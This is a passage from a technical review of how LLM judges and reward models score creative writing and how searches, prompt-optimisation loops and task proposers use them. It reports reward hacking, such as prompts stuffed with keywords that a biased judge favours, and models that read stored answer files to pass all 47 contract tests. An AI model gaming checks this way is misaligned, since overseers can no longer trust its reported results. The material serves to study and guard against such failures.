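The largest public test of this kind for stories is *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026). It uses stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to prompts and readers vote for the ones they like. The test set has 2,480 pairs of stories and the training set has 43,827. In each pair, the story with more votes counts as the better one.

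Vote counts depend on more than quality, so the researchers filtered the pairs. Each story needed at least 10 votes, and the two vote counts had to differ by at least 25%. The winner also had to be the later story, so that it could not have won by being visible for longer. The winner was the longer story in 65% of the remaining pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. The test stories date from 2023 or later and the training stories are older, which makes a judge less likely to have been trained on the test stories.

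Each untrained judge read every pair in both orders and gave a short explanation before its verdict.

| Scorer | Agreement with readers' votes |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 63.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 59.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 58.1% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters, trained as a reward model | 78% |
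| Qwen, 7 billion parameters, trained to name the better story | 78% |

Chance agreement is 50% here, so 73% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.46 and 78% to a kappa of 0.56. Training on the right data mattered more than model size, because a small model that started near chance scored higher after training than every large model.

Training a model to reason before its verdict lowered accuracy to 72%. Fein and colleagues think this suggests that reasoning adds noise to judgements of taste. The model may also have done worse because it learned its reasoning from GPT-4.1, which scored only 70% on the same test. The judges in *J1* developed their reasoning through reinforcement learning rather than copying it from another model.

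The filtering also mattered. When the researchers left out the length balancing, a 1-billion-parameter model levelled off at 70% and strongly preferred the longer story. When they ignored posting dates, it levelled off at 65%, even though it had several times as many pairs to learn from.

The trained models did much worse outside Reddit. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used the trained Llama model to pick the best and the worst. Forty-six people compared the two and preferred the story the model had scored higher 56.4% of the time. This is weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that the reward model works on new stories, because the best and worst of 64 should be the easiest pair to tell apart. The same reward model scored 67% on one other set of writing comparisons and between 47% and 54% on four more. These five sets consisted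 largely of edited or model-written text.

This result matters for anyone who wants to use such a scorer as a reward, because a policy in training produces model-written stories. A scorer can do well on LitBench by distinguishing between the work of amateur writers on Reddit, yet do little better than chance when choosing between two drafts from the same model. The final test pairs should therefore come from the policy being trained.

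Fein and colleagues acknowledge that votes also reflect jokes, timing and an author's reputation. LitBench's preferences are readers' votes, although *UniCreative* (2026), which uses LitBench to check its own reward model, describes them as expert-annotated.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025, so its 73% is a poor guide to what a current model would score. The pairs are public, so anyone choosing a judge now can rerun the test. *EnGRICH* (2026) reruns it on reward models that write critiques, counting both orders of all 2,480 pairs. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) uses a newer set of 263 pairs of longer model-written texts, from poems to promotional copy, matched for length and checked for grammatical and factual errors. Eleven professional evaluators practised with the scoring guide for eight hours, then rated the texts for creativity, style and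 emotional resonance. Their ratings reflect literary quality more closely than Reddit votes do. But with 263 pairs, a score of 73% could be off by about 5 points in either direction, so the set cannot separate judges as similar as the top three in the table.

### Position, length and family resemblance

Position bias is the easiest fault to find and correct. A judge's judgement can depend on the order of the answer options in a rubric, as well as the order of two stories it compares. In one of Rao and Callison-Burch's experiments, GPT-5.4 nano's typical error was 0.242 with the options shuffled and 0.262 without shuffling. The difference is small, but shuffling takes almost no effort.

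Length is harder to deal with, because longer answers are sometimes better. Readers favoured longer stories in the LitBench pairs, and training on unbalanced votes exaggerated that preference. If the judge is already trained, a developer can only pad drafts to measure how length affects its scores, then add a length limit in code.

A judge might also favour outputs from its own model family. One possible reason is that the training that makes a model's writing more predictable also makes the model prefer predictable writing. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tested this by comparing public checkpoints from model families, which are copies of the weights saved at successive stages of training. The models' own stories became more predictable, but their verdicts hardly changed, and no trained judge showed a stronger preference for the more predictable story than the untrained version had.

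That is reassuring about one cause of favouritism, though it doesn't rule out others. The same experiment also found that every trained judge failed a basic check when asked which of two stories was more *creative*, although both untrained models passed. A judge that seems sound can fail when the question is worded differently, so a test should use the exact prompt that training will use.

Labels showing who wrote a text can also sway a verdict. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) reports that both people and models favour writing they believe a human wrote. The remedy is to remove names and other signs of origin before judging. To find out whether any are left, one can attach an irrelevant cue to one of the two texts, without changing the text itself, and count how many verdicts change. *The Silent Judge* (2025) ran such a test on 100 LitBench pairs, with GPT-4o and Gemini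 2.5 Flash as judges. It also had the judges explain each verdict, which makes it possible to check whether they mention the cue. A judge may use the cue without mentioning it, so it is still necessary to count the changed verdicts.

### High ratings for nonsense

Surface style is the bias that most obviously affects fiction. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested it with a very plain text in which a man walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. As AFP reported in The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, he made increasingly far-fetched versions by adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon. He asked OpenAI's models to rate each version out of 10 for literary quality, and repeated the tests many times.

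The most extreme versions were almost meaningless. One contained the phrase "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum", and the models rated it highly. Heilig found that models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 consistently scored nonsense above the simpler text, even when he switched on their reasoning. Adding nonsense to an argument could also raise or lower its rating.

Heilig had published a similar experiment in August 2025, and afterwards he noticed that GPT's responses called some of his test phrases a "literary experiment". He suspects that someone at OpenAI had seen his work and changed the model to recognise them. The AFP report includes no comment from OpenAI. Whether or not he is right, a developer who borrows this test should write new nonsense, because the published phrases may be in a model's training data.

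The experiment had not been peer reviewed, and it covered only one company's models. The starting text is deliberately dull, so a low rating for it is reasonable. Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who was not involved, doubted that people are very different from the models. Having ordinary readers and editors rate the same sentences would settle that. For training, though, the comparison with people matters less than the direction of the error, which would push a policy towards the prose the judge overrates. Heilig also says that in his tests the effect could pass from one model to another when models judged each other's work.

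EQ-Bench Creative Writing, in which Claude Sonnet compares stories on nine criteria, corrects for length, position and "poetic incoherence", according to *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026).

### A judge that always picks the AI

Gary King and Steven Worthington (2026) of Harvard compared human and AI reviews of academic papers in a study that Times Higher Education reported. They took 134 human reviews of 124 papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays reviewers to comment on drafts, and had Claude Opus write a counterpart to each review. GPT-5.5 then judged the pairs by rapidPeer's criteria and rated the AI review higher in every pair. Three former editors of leading journals compared the reviews in ten randomly chosen pairs by the same criteria and preferred the AI review 87% of the time.

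The editors' verdicts are good evidence that the AI reviews were better on average, and King says he had expected to find a justification for human reviewing. But the sample is small. If each editor ranked all ten pairs, 87% is 26 verdicts out of 30, and the true figure could be anywhere from about 70% to 95%. The real range is wider, because three verdicts on the same pair are not independent.

The study shows very little about how well the judge works. GPT-5.5 agreed with the editors on 87% of verdicts, but always choosing the AI review would have matched the editors just as often. Chance agreement is also 87%, so kappa is zero. The same result could come from a judge that reads every review carefully or from one that responds only to the way language models write. The judge and the reviewer come from different companies, so the judge was not favouring its own outputs, but it could still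 favour features that the two companies' models share.

Testing the judge on different pairs would distinguish between these possibilities. With two human reviews of one paper, or two AI reviews, one containing planted errors, the judge would have to use something other than whether a human or an AI wrote the review. The same is true in training, where every draft in the group comes from the same model, so a preference for AI writing doesn't help the judge choose between them.

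### Finding a rubric that reproduces a reward model

All these tests start from a bias that someone has already thought of. OpenAI has a method for finding unexpected biases in a reward model, which outputs scores without explanations. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for a written rubric that leads an ordinary judge to make the same choices as the reward model. If the search succeeds, the rubric describes in readable form what the reward model rewards.

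The method, called ARGO, trains a language model to write such rubrics with reinforcement learning:

1. The rubric writer proposes several rubrics.
2. A judge with fixed weights applies each rubric to pairs of responses, and the program measures how closely its preferences match the reward model's.
3. The update makes rubrics with a closer match more likely.
4. The program rewrites the rubric writer's prompt in the light of what worked and what failed, and the process repeats.

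The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares probabilities and not just choices. Suppose the reward model gives response A an 80% chance of being preferred to B. A judge that also says 80% gets a divergence of 0. One that says 60% gets

0.8 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.4) = 0.09

and one that says 20% gets 0.83. The rubric thus has to reproduce how strong a preference is as well as its direction.

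Sodhi and colleagues applied the method to two reward models, one that had learned from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and one that had learned from experts who knew OpenAI's policies well. The rubric for the ordinary users' model rewarded concrete results such as code, lists and names, "even if minor inaccuracies" were present. It also rewarded a confident tone and answers that accepted the user's premise, and penalised caution. The rubric for the experts' model rewarded short, direct answers and penalised invented details and false claims to have done something, such as sending an email. The two groups also saw different prompts and responses, so taste alone does not explain the contrast.

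The researchers link the first set of preferences to the sycophantic GPT-4o update of 2025. A third reward model, trained on people's choices between web pages, gave more weight to layout and typography than to whether the page worked. In one example, it scored the better-looking page higher even though some of its buttons were broken. A developer who learns this before training can add a separate check that clicks the buttons.

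The rubrics became simpler as the search went on. Early rubrics for the experts' model capped the total score whenever certain faults occurred. Later ones mostly dropped the caps and left the weighing to the judge, and they matched the reward model better.

For the ordinary users' model, rubrics at the end of training reached about 76% accuracy on new pairs, compared with about 64% for rubrics trained directly on the users' choices. Sodhi and colleagues suggest that the reward model smooths out noise in those choices. But the rubric still gets about one pair in four wrong, and some of those errors may reflect a preference that nobody has put into words. A bias that the judge shares with the reward model could also stay hidden. If both favour long answers, the judge will match the reward model's preference for them even if the rubric doesn't mention length. Running the same judge with an empty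 rubric would show how much of the agreement doesn't depend on the rubric.

The search also produces only one rubric for a whole domain, which is coarse when the domain includes both sales reports and legal documents. The search can reveal a bad preference, but Sodhi and colleagues say it is still unclear whether deleting that line from the rubric and training a policy on the edited version would reliably remove the behaviour without causing a new problem.

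## Searching for better outputs with a score

A developer can use a judge to improve outputs without training anything. The simplest way is to have it pick from finished drafts. More complex searches revise one draft many times, generate new drafts from a population of earlier ones, or keep the best draft of each kind.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n keeps the highest-scoring of n drafts that the model wrote independently for one prompt. The winner is usually worse than its score suggests, because the top draft usually scored highest partly by being good and partly by being overrated. Suppose the drafts' true quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and the judge adds an independent error with the same spread. The variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above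 the mean, so the winner scores about 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5 units higher than an average draft. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread, so on average each accounts for half of that lead, and the winner is 1.25 units better than an average draft.

| Drafts | Apparent lead of the winner | True lead | True lead if the judge made no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
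| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 2.34 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Improving the judge can help as much as enlarging the search. If the judge's errors vary at random from call to call, averaging four scores per draft halves their spread. Sixteen drafts scored four times each then give a true lead of 1.58, close to the 1.66 from 64 drafts scored once. Both methods use 64 judge calls, but the first requires only a quarter as many drafts. Averaging does not reduce a consistent bias, such as one toward ornate prose.

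The example also assumes that very large scoring errors are as rare as very large differences in quality. If the judge occasionally gives full marks to nonsense, a bigger search will find more of it, and true quality can fall as n grows. This is called overoptimisation.

A second calculation measures how far selection moves the outputs from what the model would normally write. The measure is again the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and it has an upper limit:

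divergence ≤ log n − (n − 1) ÷ n

where log is the natural logarithm. For 16 drafts the limit is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84, and for 1,000 drafts it is 5.91.

The formula follows from ranking the outputs by score. Let u be the share of the model's outputs that score no higher than a given one. For a single output, u is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. For the best of n outputs, u has a probability density of n × u^(n−1), which is concentrated near 1. The divergence is the average of log(n × u^(n−1)) over these best outputs, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

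This derivation assumes that the model almost never writes the same output twice, but many papers used the formula as the exact divergence for any model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper limit. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely replies, one better than the other. No matter how many replies the program samples, it can at most return the better one every time, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula's value grows without bound. They also showed that the gap between the formula and the true divergence is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the model's most likely output. If no lighthouse story has a probability above one in a million, the gap for 16 drafts is less than 0.0005. The formula is therefore nearly exact for stories but can be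 far too high for one-word answers.

Beirami and colleagues also proved that the winner beats a fresh draft from the same model at most n ÷ (n + 1) of the time, or 94% for 16 drafts, because the fresh draft has one chance in n + 1 of being the best of them all. In this result, one draft beats another if the scorer rates it higher. With the noisy judge in the example above, the winner is truly better than a fresh draft only about 83% of the time.

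A small divergence suggests that the model has kept most of its abilities. Beirami and colleagues cite several studies in which best-of-n matched or beat reinforcement learning in win rate for a given divergence.

### A reward model trained on expert edits

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, built a scorer for this kind of search. Professional writers had edited 1,282 paragraphs written by language models, removing clichés, purple prose and needless explanation, and each paragraph had a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing. The researchers assumed the edited version was better and used 1,000 of the pairs to train a small reward model to pick the better paragraph and predict the scores.

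The reward model averaged 74.3% accuracy across five datasets containing 4,729 judgments of writing quality, compared with 64.3% for OpenAI's o3 and 40.9% for GPT-4o. It was right 99.8% of the time on pairs that set human writing against a model's imitation, but a commercial AI detector scored 100% on the same pairs without judging quality. The reward model averaged 68% on the other four datasets. It scored 67% when people wrote both passages and 51%, about chance, on the public's general chatbot preferences.

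The search began with 100 first drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. An editing model found and rewrote weak phrases in each draft 20 times, and the program discarded any result that scored below the first draft. Nine experienced writers then ranked the first draft, a random surviving edit and the highest-scoring edit without seeing the scores. Three writers ranked each set.

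The highest-scoring edit had an average rank of 1.58, against 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the first draft, so most of the improvement came from selecting among the edits. The writers preferred the reward model's choice 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when the scores were more than one point apart. When the gap was half a point or less, an individual writer agreed with the model's choice only 55% of the time. A program could reasonably keep the first draft unless an edit scores clearly higher.

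The expert-edit model did much worse in a later test on whole stories. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,133 prompts, each with one preferred story and three rejected ones. The expert-edit model picked the preferred story 24.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. GPT-4o scored 66.3%, and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that Xia and colleagues trained on about 100,000 story pairs scored 75.0%.

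The test's labels partly explain this. Four language models chose most of the preferred stories by vote, and people then checked the choices, so the test partly rewards agreement with models' taste. The expert-edit model was trained on the work of writers who were correcting that taste. Its training data also contained only paragraphs of 150 to 400 words, which give little evidence about plot. Its success with edited paragraphs is a reason to use it to choose among edits, but hardly supports using it for stories.

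### Hill-climbing on a draft

Best-of-n starts afresh with every draft. Hill-climbing builds on the best one so far:

1. The judge scores a first draft.
2. A model writes a revision.
3. The judge scores the revision, and the program keeps it only if the score has risen.
4. The loop repeats until the budget runs out or many revisions in a row have failed.

The method can get stuck on a draft that is good but not the best. In lighthouse draft C, the keeper repairs the radio and warns a ship. To reach draft D, in which the radio stays dead, the program must first remove the repair. That leaves the warning unexplained, so the score falls and the program rejects the change. Trying several first drafts or allowing larger revisions helps.

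Noise in the scores creates a different problem, because the loop compares each revision with the highest score so far. Suppose the judge's scores for draft C average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the model writes 15 revisions that are equally good. The highest of the 16 scores will average about 0.69, so the best score rises even though the drafts haven't improved. Scoring the old and new drafts again in each round prevents this false rise. Requiring the new draft to score at least 0.12 higher also rejects more than 19 in 20 of the changes that make no difference, but the loop will then miss many small improvements.

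Neither precaution helps against a consistent bias, because every revision that the judge scores higher for the wrong reason is kept, and later revisions build on it. Lech Mazur, who runs a public benchmark of short stories by language models, took this kind of refinement unusually far. In February 2026 he published six stories, each the result of hundreds of edits, ratings, comparisons and debates by a panel of leading models. Models outside the panel also rated the stories highly, and Mazur presented the stories as close to the best then possible.

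One reader objected that the stories were full of the bad habits of machine writing. Mazur replied that they were meant to be the kind of story that language models rate as the best. Every story had to include ten required elements, a constraint that in his view almost never produces something people enjoy, so the search was not the only cause. But he also found that models did not rate an unconstrained story any higher, so their scores apparently did not reflect a difference that he expected human readers to notice. Ratings from outside models guard against one judge's quirks but not against a taste that many models share. A blind comparison of the first and final drafts by human readers would show whether the hundreds of edits had helped.

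### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary search avoids relying on a single draft by keeping a population:

1. The model writes a varied set of drafts, and the scorer scores them.
2. The program picks one or more parents, usually favouring high scores.
3. The model writes a new draft based on the parents.
4. The scorer scores the new draft, which replaces a weaker member of the population if it is good enough.
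5. The process repeats for many generations.

With drafts C and D as parents, the model might write about a keeper who gets the dead radio working and finds he preferred its silence. Hill-climbing from either draft alone would probably not produce this story. The search can also keep a weaker draft with a useful idea long enough for a later draft to use it.

The method has succeeded most clearly where code computes the score. In 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, which evolves computer programs. Gemini models propose changes to the code, and a test program runs each version and measures the result. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best previous general method. Anyone can confirm the result by working through the algebra. Open-source successors such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve also use code to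 score the programs they evolve.

An exact test has no scoring error, so the winning output is as good as it looks. A search can then accumulate small gains over thousands of generations without also accumulating a judge's mistakes. The test program may still have a loophole, such as timing a calculation without checking the answer. A developer who finds the loophole can usually close it with more code, though nobody can write a similar check for something like a sentimental ending.

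Evolutionary search also tends to lose variety. If draft D scores highest and has the most offspring, all twenty drafts in the population may soon be versions of its story about a man listening to a dead radio.

### Keeping the best of each kind

Quality-diversity search preserves variety by dividing outputs into kinds and keeping the highest-scoring output of each kind. The usual algorithm, MAP-Elites, arranges the kinds in a grid. For the lighthouse brief, one axis might run from bleak to hopeful endings and the other from realistic to fantastic events.

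1. The program picks a story from the grid at random.
2. A model writes a variation on it.
3. A judge rates the new story's quality and decides which cell it belongs in.
4. The new story goes into that cell if the cell is empty or if its quality beats that of the story already there.

Draft D, with a score of 0.8, might occupy the cell for bleak, realistic stories, and draft C, with a score of 0.6, the cell for hopeful, realistic ones. A new hopeful, realistic story with a score of 0.7 would replace C, even though D has a higher score than both. The program would discard a bleak, realistic story with a score of 0.7 because D's score is higher.

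Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023) were early in using language models for both writing and judging in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*. In their main experiments, a 13-billion-parameter model wrote opinions about plant-based food and stories about a spy and a politician. To score quality, they asked the judge model a yes-or-no question and used the probability of each answer. The judge also placed stories on a scale from romance to horror or from a happy ending to a tragic one. Each search ran for 2,000 steps.

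By the judge's own scores, the method clearly beat the alternatives at filling the grid with good texts. The researchers and some colleagues then rated samples without knowing which method had produced them. The last column below combines their quality ratings with the number of kinds they recognised.

| Method | Quality rating from people | Quality and variety, from people |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling from one fixed prompt | 4.13 | 0.767 |
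| Search for quality alone | 3.53 | 0.650 |
| Quality-diversity search | 3.90 | 0.772 |

In people's ratings, quality-diversity search tied with sampling from a fixed prompt, which involved no search. The search for quality alone did worst in both columns, even though it selected texts by the judge's quality score. Bradley and colleagues found that the judge's ratings mostly followed people's but became less reliable among texts scoring between 0.995 and 1, where they suspected reward hacking. A search that always keeps the highest score will collect texts from that range.

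They also used GPT-4 to write and rate poems in five genres and five tones. After 200 steps, the search had a total score of 130, compared with 76 for 200 poems written without guidance. But asking GPT-4 for a random genre and tone each time did about as well as a version of the search that named the target genre and tone for each rewrite. When a developer can name the kinds of poem in advance, it makes sense to try asking for each one first. Search is more useful when a new poem should develop an earlier one, or when some kinds are hard to produce on request.

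The grid preserves only the differences its axes describe. When one axis ran from a heroic spy to a heroic politician, many stories focused on the hero and neglected what happened between the two characters. A later method, Rainbow Teaming (2024), used a grid to collect prompts that provoke unsafe replies, sorted by type of risk and style of attack. These categories are easier to list than the ways good stories can differ.

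For creative work, a person can make the final choice from a varied set of outputs. *Towards Better LLM Creative Writing*, an essay on gwern.net, describes trying this on several pieces, with a prompt that tells the model to brainstorm, rank its ideas and select among them. It concludes that models finally seem good enough for a person to curate something worthwhile from the results. This is a much weaker claim than saying the model's own ranking finds the best idea.

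### Searching over prompts

Hill-climbing can also revise a model's prompt. One model reads the failures from a set of test cases and rewrites the prompt, and the program keeps the new prompt if the average score rises. This takes much less compute than training but carries a similar risk, because a bad prompt affects every later output.

The field report *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, September 2026) describes several months of running such loops on contract analysis, compliance checks and code assessment. In one case, a judge compared a model's explanation of a faulty contract clause with a human reviewer's, but gave too much weight to certain keywords. The loop arrived at a prompt that made the model begin every explanation with boilerplate full of those keywords, and the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model's precision at finding faulty clauses did not improve.

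A separate loop tuned a judge of code quality to match reference scores from 1 to 5. After tuning on 15 code directories, the judge matched the reference score exactly on 12 of them (80%). On the full set of 54 directories, it matched 51.9%. If the full set includes the 12 matches from tuning, the judge matched 16 of the other 39 directories, or 41%.

Overfitting is the most likely explanation, though the samples are too small to measure it well. Twelve matches out of 15 could reflect a true match rate anywhere from about 55% to 93%. The labels also came from different sources. Senior engineers scored the first 15 directories, but a model calibrated to their scores labelled the other 39, so most of the larger test measures agreement between two models.

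Wahi also rewrote this judge's rubric over four rounds, but agreement never rose above the original 46.3%. Telling the judge to give its reasons before its score then raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. Wahi concludes that specifying the order of a judge's output works better than refining its instructions. This conclusion needs a larger test, because the gain was five directories over the previous round and three over the original prompt, and each result was measured once.

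Errors outside the judge can corrupt a loop's results just as badly. In an early prototype, the optimiser replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder, and the judge's replies no longer contained any scores. The surrounding code recorded each missing score as 3. A constant 3 can have a lower average error than a lenient judge. If experts give three programs 2, 3 and 4, and the judge gives them 4, 4 and 5, the judge is off by 1.33 points on average, while a constant 3 is off by only 0.67. The prototype's average error fell in the same way, from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop promoted the placeholder. In another case, a data bug had reversed some labels, and the loop deleted correct rules about tax clauses to match them.

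In Wahi's later design, a model reviews each proposed edit, but code decides whether to keep it. Code first rejects edits that add too many examples or break the output format. If the reviewer then approves an edit, the program reruns the tests and reverses the edit if the pass rate falls. Over roughly fifty rounds, these safeguards stopped 13 edits or results. Six were approved edits that made performance worse, including one that cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Rerunning the tests uses the most tokens. In one run it used about 45 million, while diagnosing the failures, rewriting the prompt and reviewing the edit used about 15,000.

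Wahi also recommends planting a case that no honest answer can pass. The idea came from a set of 47 contract cases in which one entry mistakenly required the model to report an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation. Models that could open files found stored copies of the expected answers and passed all 47 cases, including the mistaken one. Without access to the files, the pass rate was 68.1%.

The remaining safeguard is a set of test cases withheld from the optimiser. In Wahi's largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on 81 tuning cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers this the best evidence that a loop produced a general improvement, but 10.5 points is only two of the 19 cases, and rerunning an unchanged suite could change the result by one case. If the same judge scores the held-out cases, they also cannot expose a prompt that exploits words the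 judge scores highly, because those words will raise the held-out scores too. Detecting this requires a different judge or people who read a sample of the outputs.

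## Having a model propose training tasks from mixed data

Training takes thousands of prompts, and people write them slowly, so a language model can write them instead. That model is the proposer, though many papers call it the challenger and call the policy the solver. The approach began with Self-Instruct (2022), which used a language model to turn a few example prompts into a fixed set of new ones. In newer systems, the proposer keeps writing tasks while the policy trains, and it earns a reward for tasks that suit the policy's current ability. Some proposers start with only an instruction, while others start with a document.

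### From a document to a training task

Research papers are a useful source of training tasks because each one contains a hard problem and a way of dealing with it. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) turned papers into research-planning tasks. Each task states a goal, and the policy writes a plan for reaching it.

1. The proposer, Llama 4 Maverick, reads a paper and describes up to three ideas in it that it had not met before.
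2. For each idea, it writes a research goal, which describes the situation the researchers faced before they had the idea. It also writes 15 rubric items and a reference plan.
3. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, cuts the rubric to 10 items and scores the goal, the rubric and the reference plan.
4. The candidate with the highest average score enters the training set, and the program discards the others.

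The policy receives only the goal, while the judge also receives the rubric and the reference plan, which makes judging a plan easier than writing one.

One of these goals is to find an automatic way to improve the documentation that language models read before using software tools. Five of its ten rubric items restate requirements from the goal, such as full automation. The other five cover things the goal leaves out, such as deciding when to stop revising. If the goal had included them, a plan could have earned those points by repeating the goal.

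One unstated item requires a trial-and-error method, which was the paper's own solution, so a good plan that used a different method would lose the point. Experts who reviewed the machine-learning rubrics rated 84% of the items as necessary for a good plan, so roughly one item in six might penalise a sound alternative.

The same procedure could produce a story task from, for example, the memoir of a lighthouse keeper who sat every evening beside a broken radio.

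| Step | Story task | Research-planning task |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a passage | A page of the memoir | A paper on tool documentation |
| Write the task | A 300-word story about a lighthouse keeper, with a broken radio | A plan for improving the documentation automatically |
| Hide the marking material | The memoir page and a rubric | Ten rubric items and a reference plan |
| Check that it is answerable | The brief names nobody who appears only in the memoir | A model that has read the paper can meet the rubric |
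| Check for leaks | The brief does not mention the evenings beside the radio | The goal does not mention trial and error |
| Check for duplicates | No other brief has the same situation | No other task comes from the same paper |
| Measure difficulty | The policy's drafts get clearly different scores | The policy's plans meet different numbers of items |

The prompt should also let the proposer reject unsuitable text. *Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna et al., 2026) told its proposer to extract or summarise a coherent passage from a web page, and to return nothing if the page contained no suitable one. Someone also has to remove names and private details from conversations before a model turns them into prompts.

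Two trials can test for leaks and answerability together. One model attempts the task with the source, and another attempts it with the prompt alone. If both do well, the task is too easy or the prompt gives too much away. If both do badly, the task may be impossible or the rubric may be wrong. These trials would have flagged the reference plans in the work by Goel and colleagues. Llama had the paper and the rubric when it wrote the plans, yet Claude judged that they met only 24% of the rubric items. The researchers attribute the low score to Llama leaving out important details and writing vague summaries.

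The filtering step had little effect on the result. A 4-billion-parameter policy met 29.7% of rubric items when trained on the filtered tasks and 28.8% without the filtering, a difference within the margin of error. However, this filter compared candidates from the same paper and did not measure whether a task suited the policy.

### Rewards for tasks that the policy solves half the time

Difficulty is easiest to measure when answers are right or wrong. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, had the policy answer each proposed maths question ten times and treated the most common answer as correct. If p is the share of answers that match it, the proposer's reward is

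reward = 1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|

Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, took the correct answer from a document instead and used eight attempts. Their reward depends on the variance of the results, which is p(1 − p) when p is the share of correct answers:

reward = e^(−(p(1 − p) − 0.25)² ÷ 0.02)

At 90% success, the variance is 0.09, which is 0.16 below its maximum, so the reward is e^(−1.28), or 0.28. According to Liu and colleagues, the proposer in *Absolute Zero* (2025) earns one minus the policy's success rate.

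| Success rate | R-Zero | SPICE | Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.10 |

Tasks with a success rate near 50% are useful because GRPO provides no training signal when every answer in a group gets the same score. With eight answers per group, that happens less than 1% of the time at a 50% success rate, but 43% of the time at 90%.

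Liu and colleagues tested these rewards in their own system, along with a simpler reward that equals 1 for any task the policy sometimes solves and sometimes fails. The policy was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Proposer's reward | Maths average | General reasoning average |
|---|---|---|
| One minus success rate | 48.2 | 30.8 |
| Any mixed result | 48.6 | 31.6 |
| R-Zero's formula | 50.0 | 33.9 |
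| SPICE's formula | 50.6 | 35.0 |

The two rewards that peak at 50% did best. They differed by about a point, which may be due to chance, so the exact shape of the peak probably matters less than its position.

The reward changes what the proposer tends to write but doesn't guarantee that each question is suitable. R-Zero and a follow-up, *Learning What to Practice* (2026), therefore filter a new pool of questions written by the updated proposer. R-Zero keeps a question only if three to seven of the ten answers match the most common one.

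Ten answers give only a rough estimate of how often the policy solves a question, so some easy questions pass the filter. Suppose a pool of 1,000 questions with known answers contains 100 that the policy solves half the time and 900 that it solves 90% of the time. The filter keeps about 89 of the first kind and 63 of the second, so two-fifths of the training set is too easy. Filtering the remaining 152 questions again, with ten new answers each, would leave about 79 of the first kind and 4 of the second. This takes little extra compute because the second filter runs on so few questions.

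### Difficulty when scores are graded

Tasks such as writing a story have no success rate, so *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) instead uses two measures based on scores between 0 and 1. While the proposer trains, its reward is one minus the policy's average score, less a penalty for repetition. The system then selects the tasks with the largest standard deviation of scores for the policy.

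The standard deviation of the scores serves the same purpose as p(1 − p) for right-or-wrong answers. It is higher for the brief behind the four original lighthouse drafts than for a brief whose drafts all score 0.5, although the average score is the same.

The proposer earns a high reward when drafts score low on average, but the selection step favors tasks whose scores vary. A brief that no model could satisfy therefore earns a high reward, and the selection step then discards it if every draft fails equally. Rewarding the proposer for the spread in scores would waste fewer tasks.

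A spread of scores can also come from an unreliable judge. To correct for this, a developer can have the judge score one draft several times and subtract the variance of those scores from the variance across drafts. If scores across drafts have a standard deviation of 0.10 and repeated scores for one draft have a standard deviation of 0.08, differences between drafts account for a standard deviation of only √(0.0100 − 0.0064), or 0.06. Without this correction, the selection step favours briefs that the judge scores inconsistently.

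J-Zero's scorer was an 8-billion-parameter reward model. With the scorer fixed, the loop raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average on three open-ended benchmarks from 9.6 to 16.4. Updating the scorer during training raised the average to 20.8, and the score on EQ-Bench Creative Writing rose from 20.8 to 30.4. Language models scored these benchmarks, so some of the gains may come from learning to produce what language models score highly.

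Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, do without a judge. Their proposer writes a task and a hint. The policy answers the task without the hint, and the program then measures how much less probable that answer would have been with it:

reward = average over the answer's tokens of (log probability without the hint − log probability with the hint)

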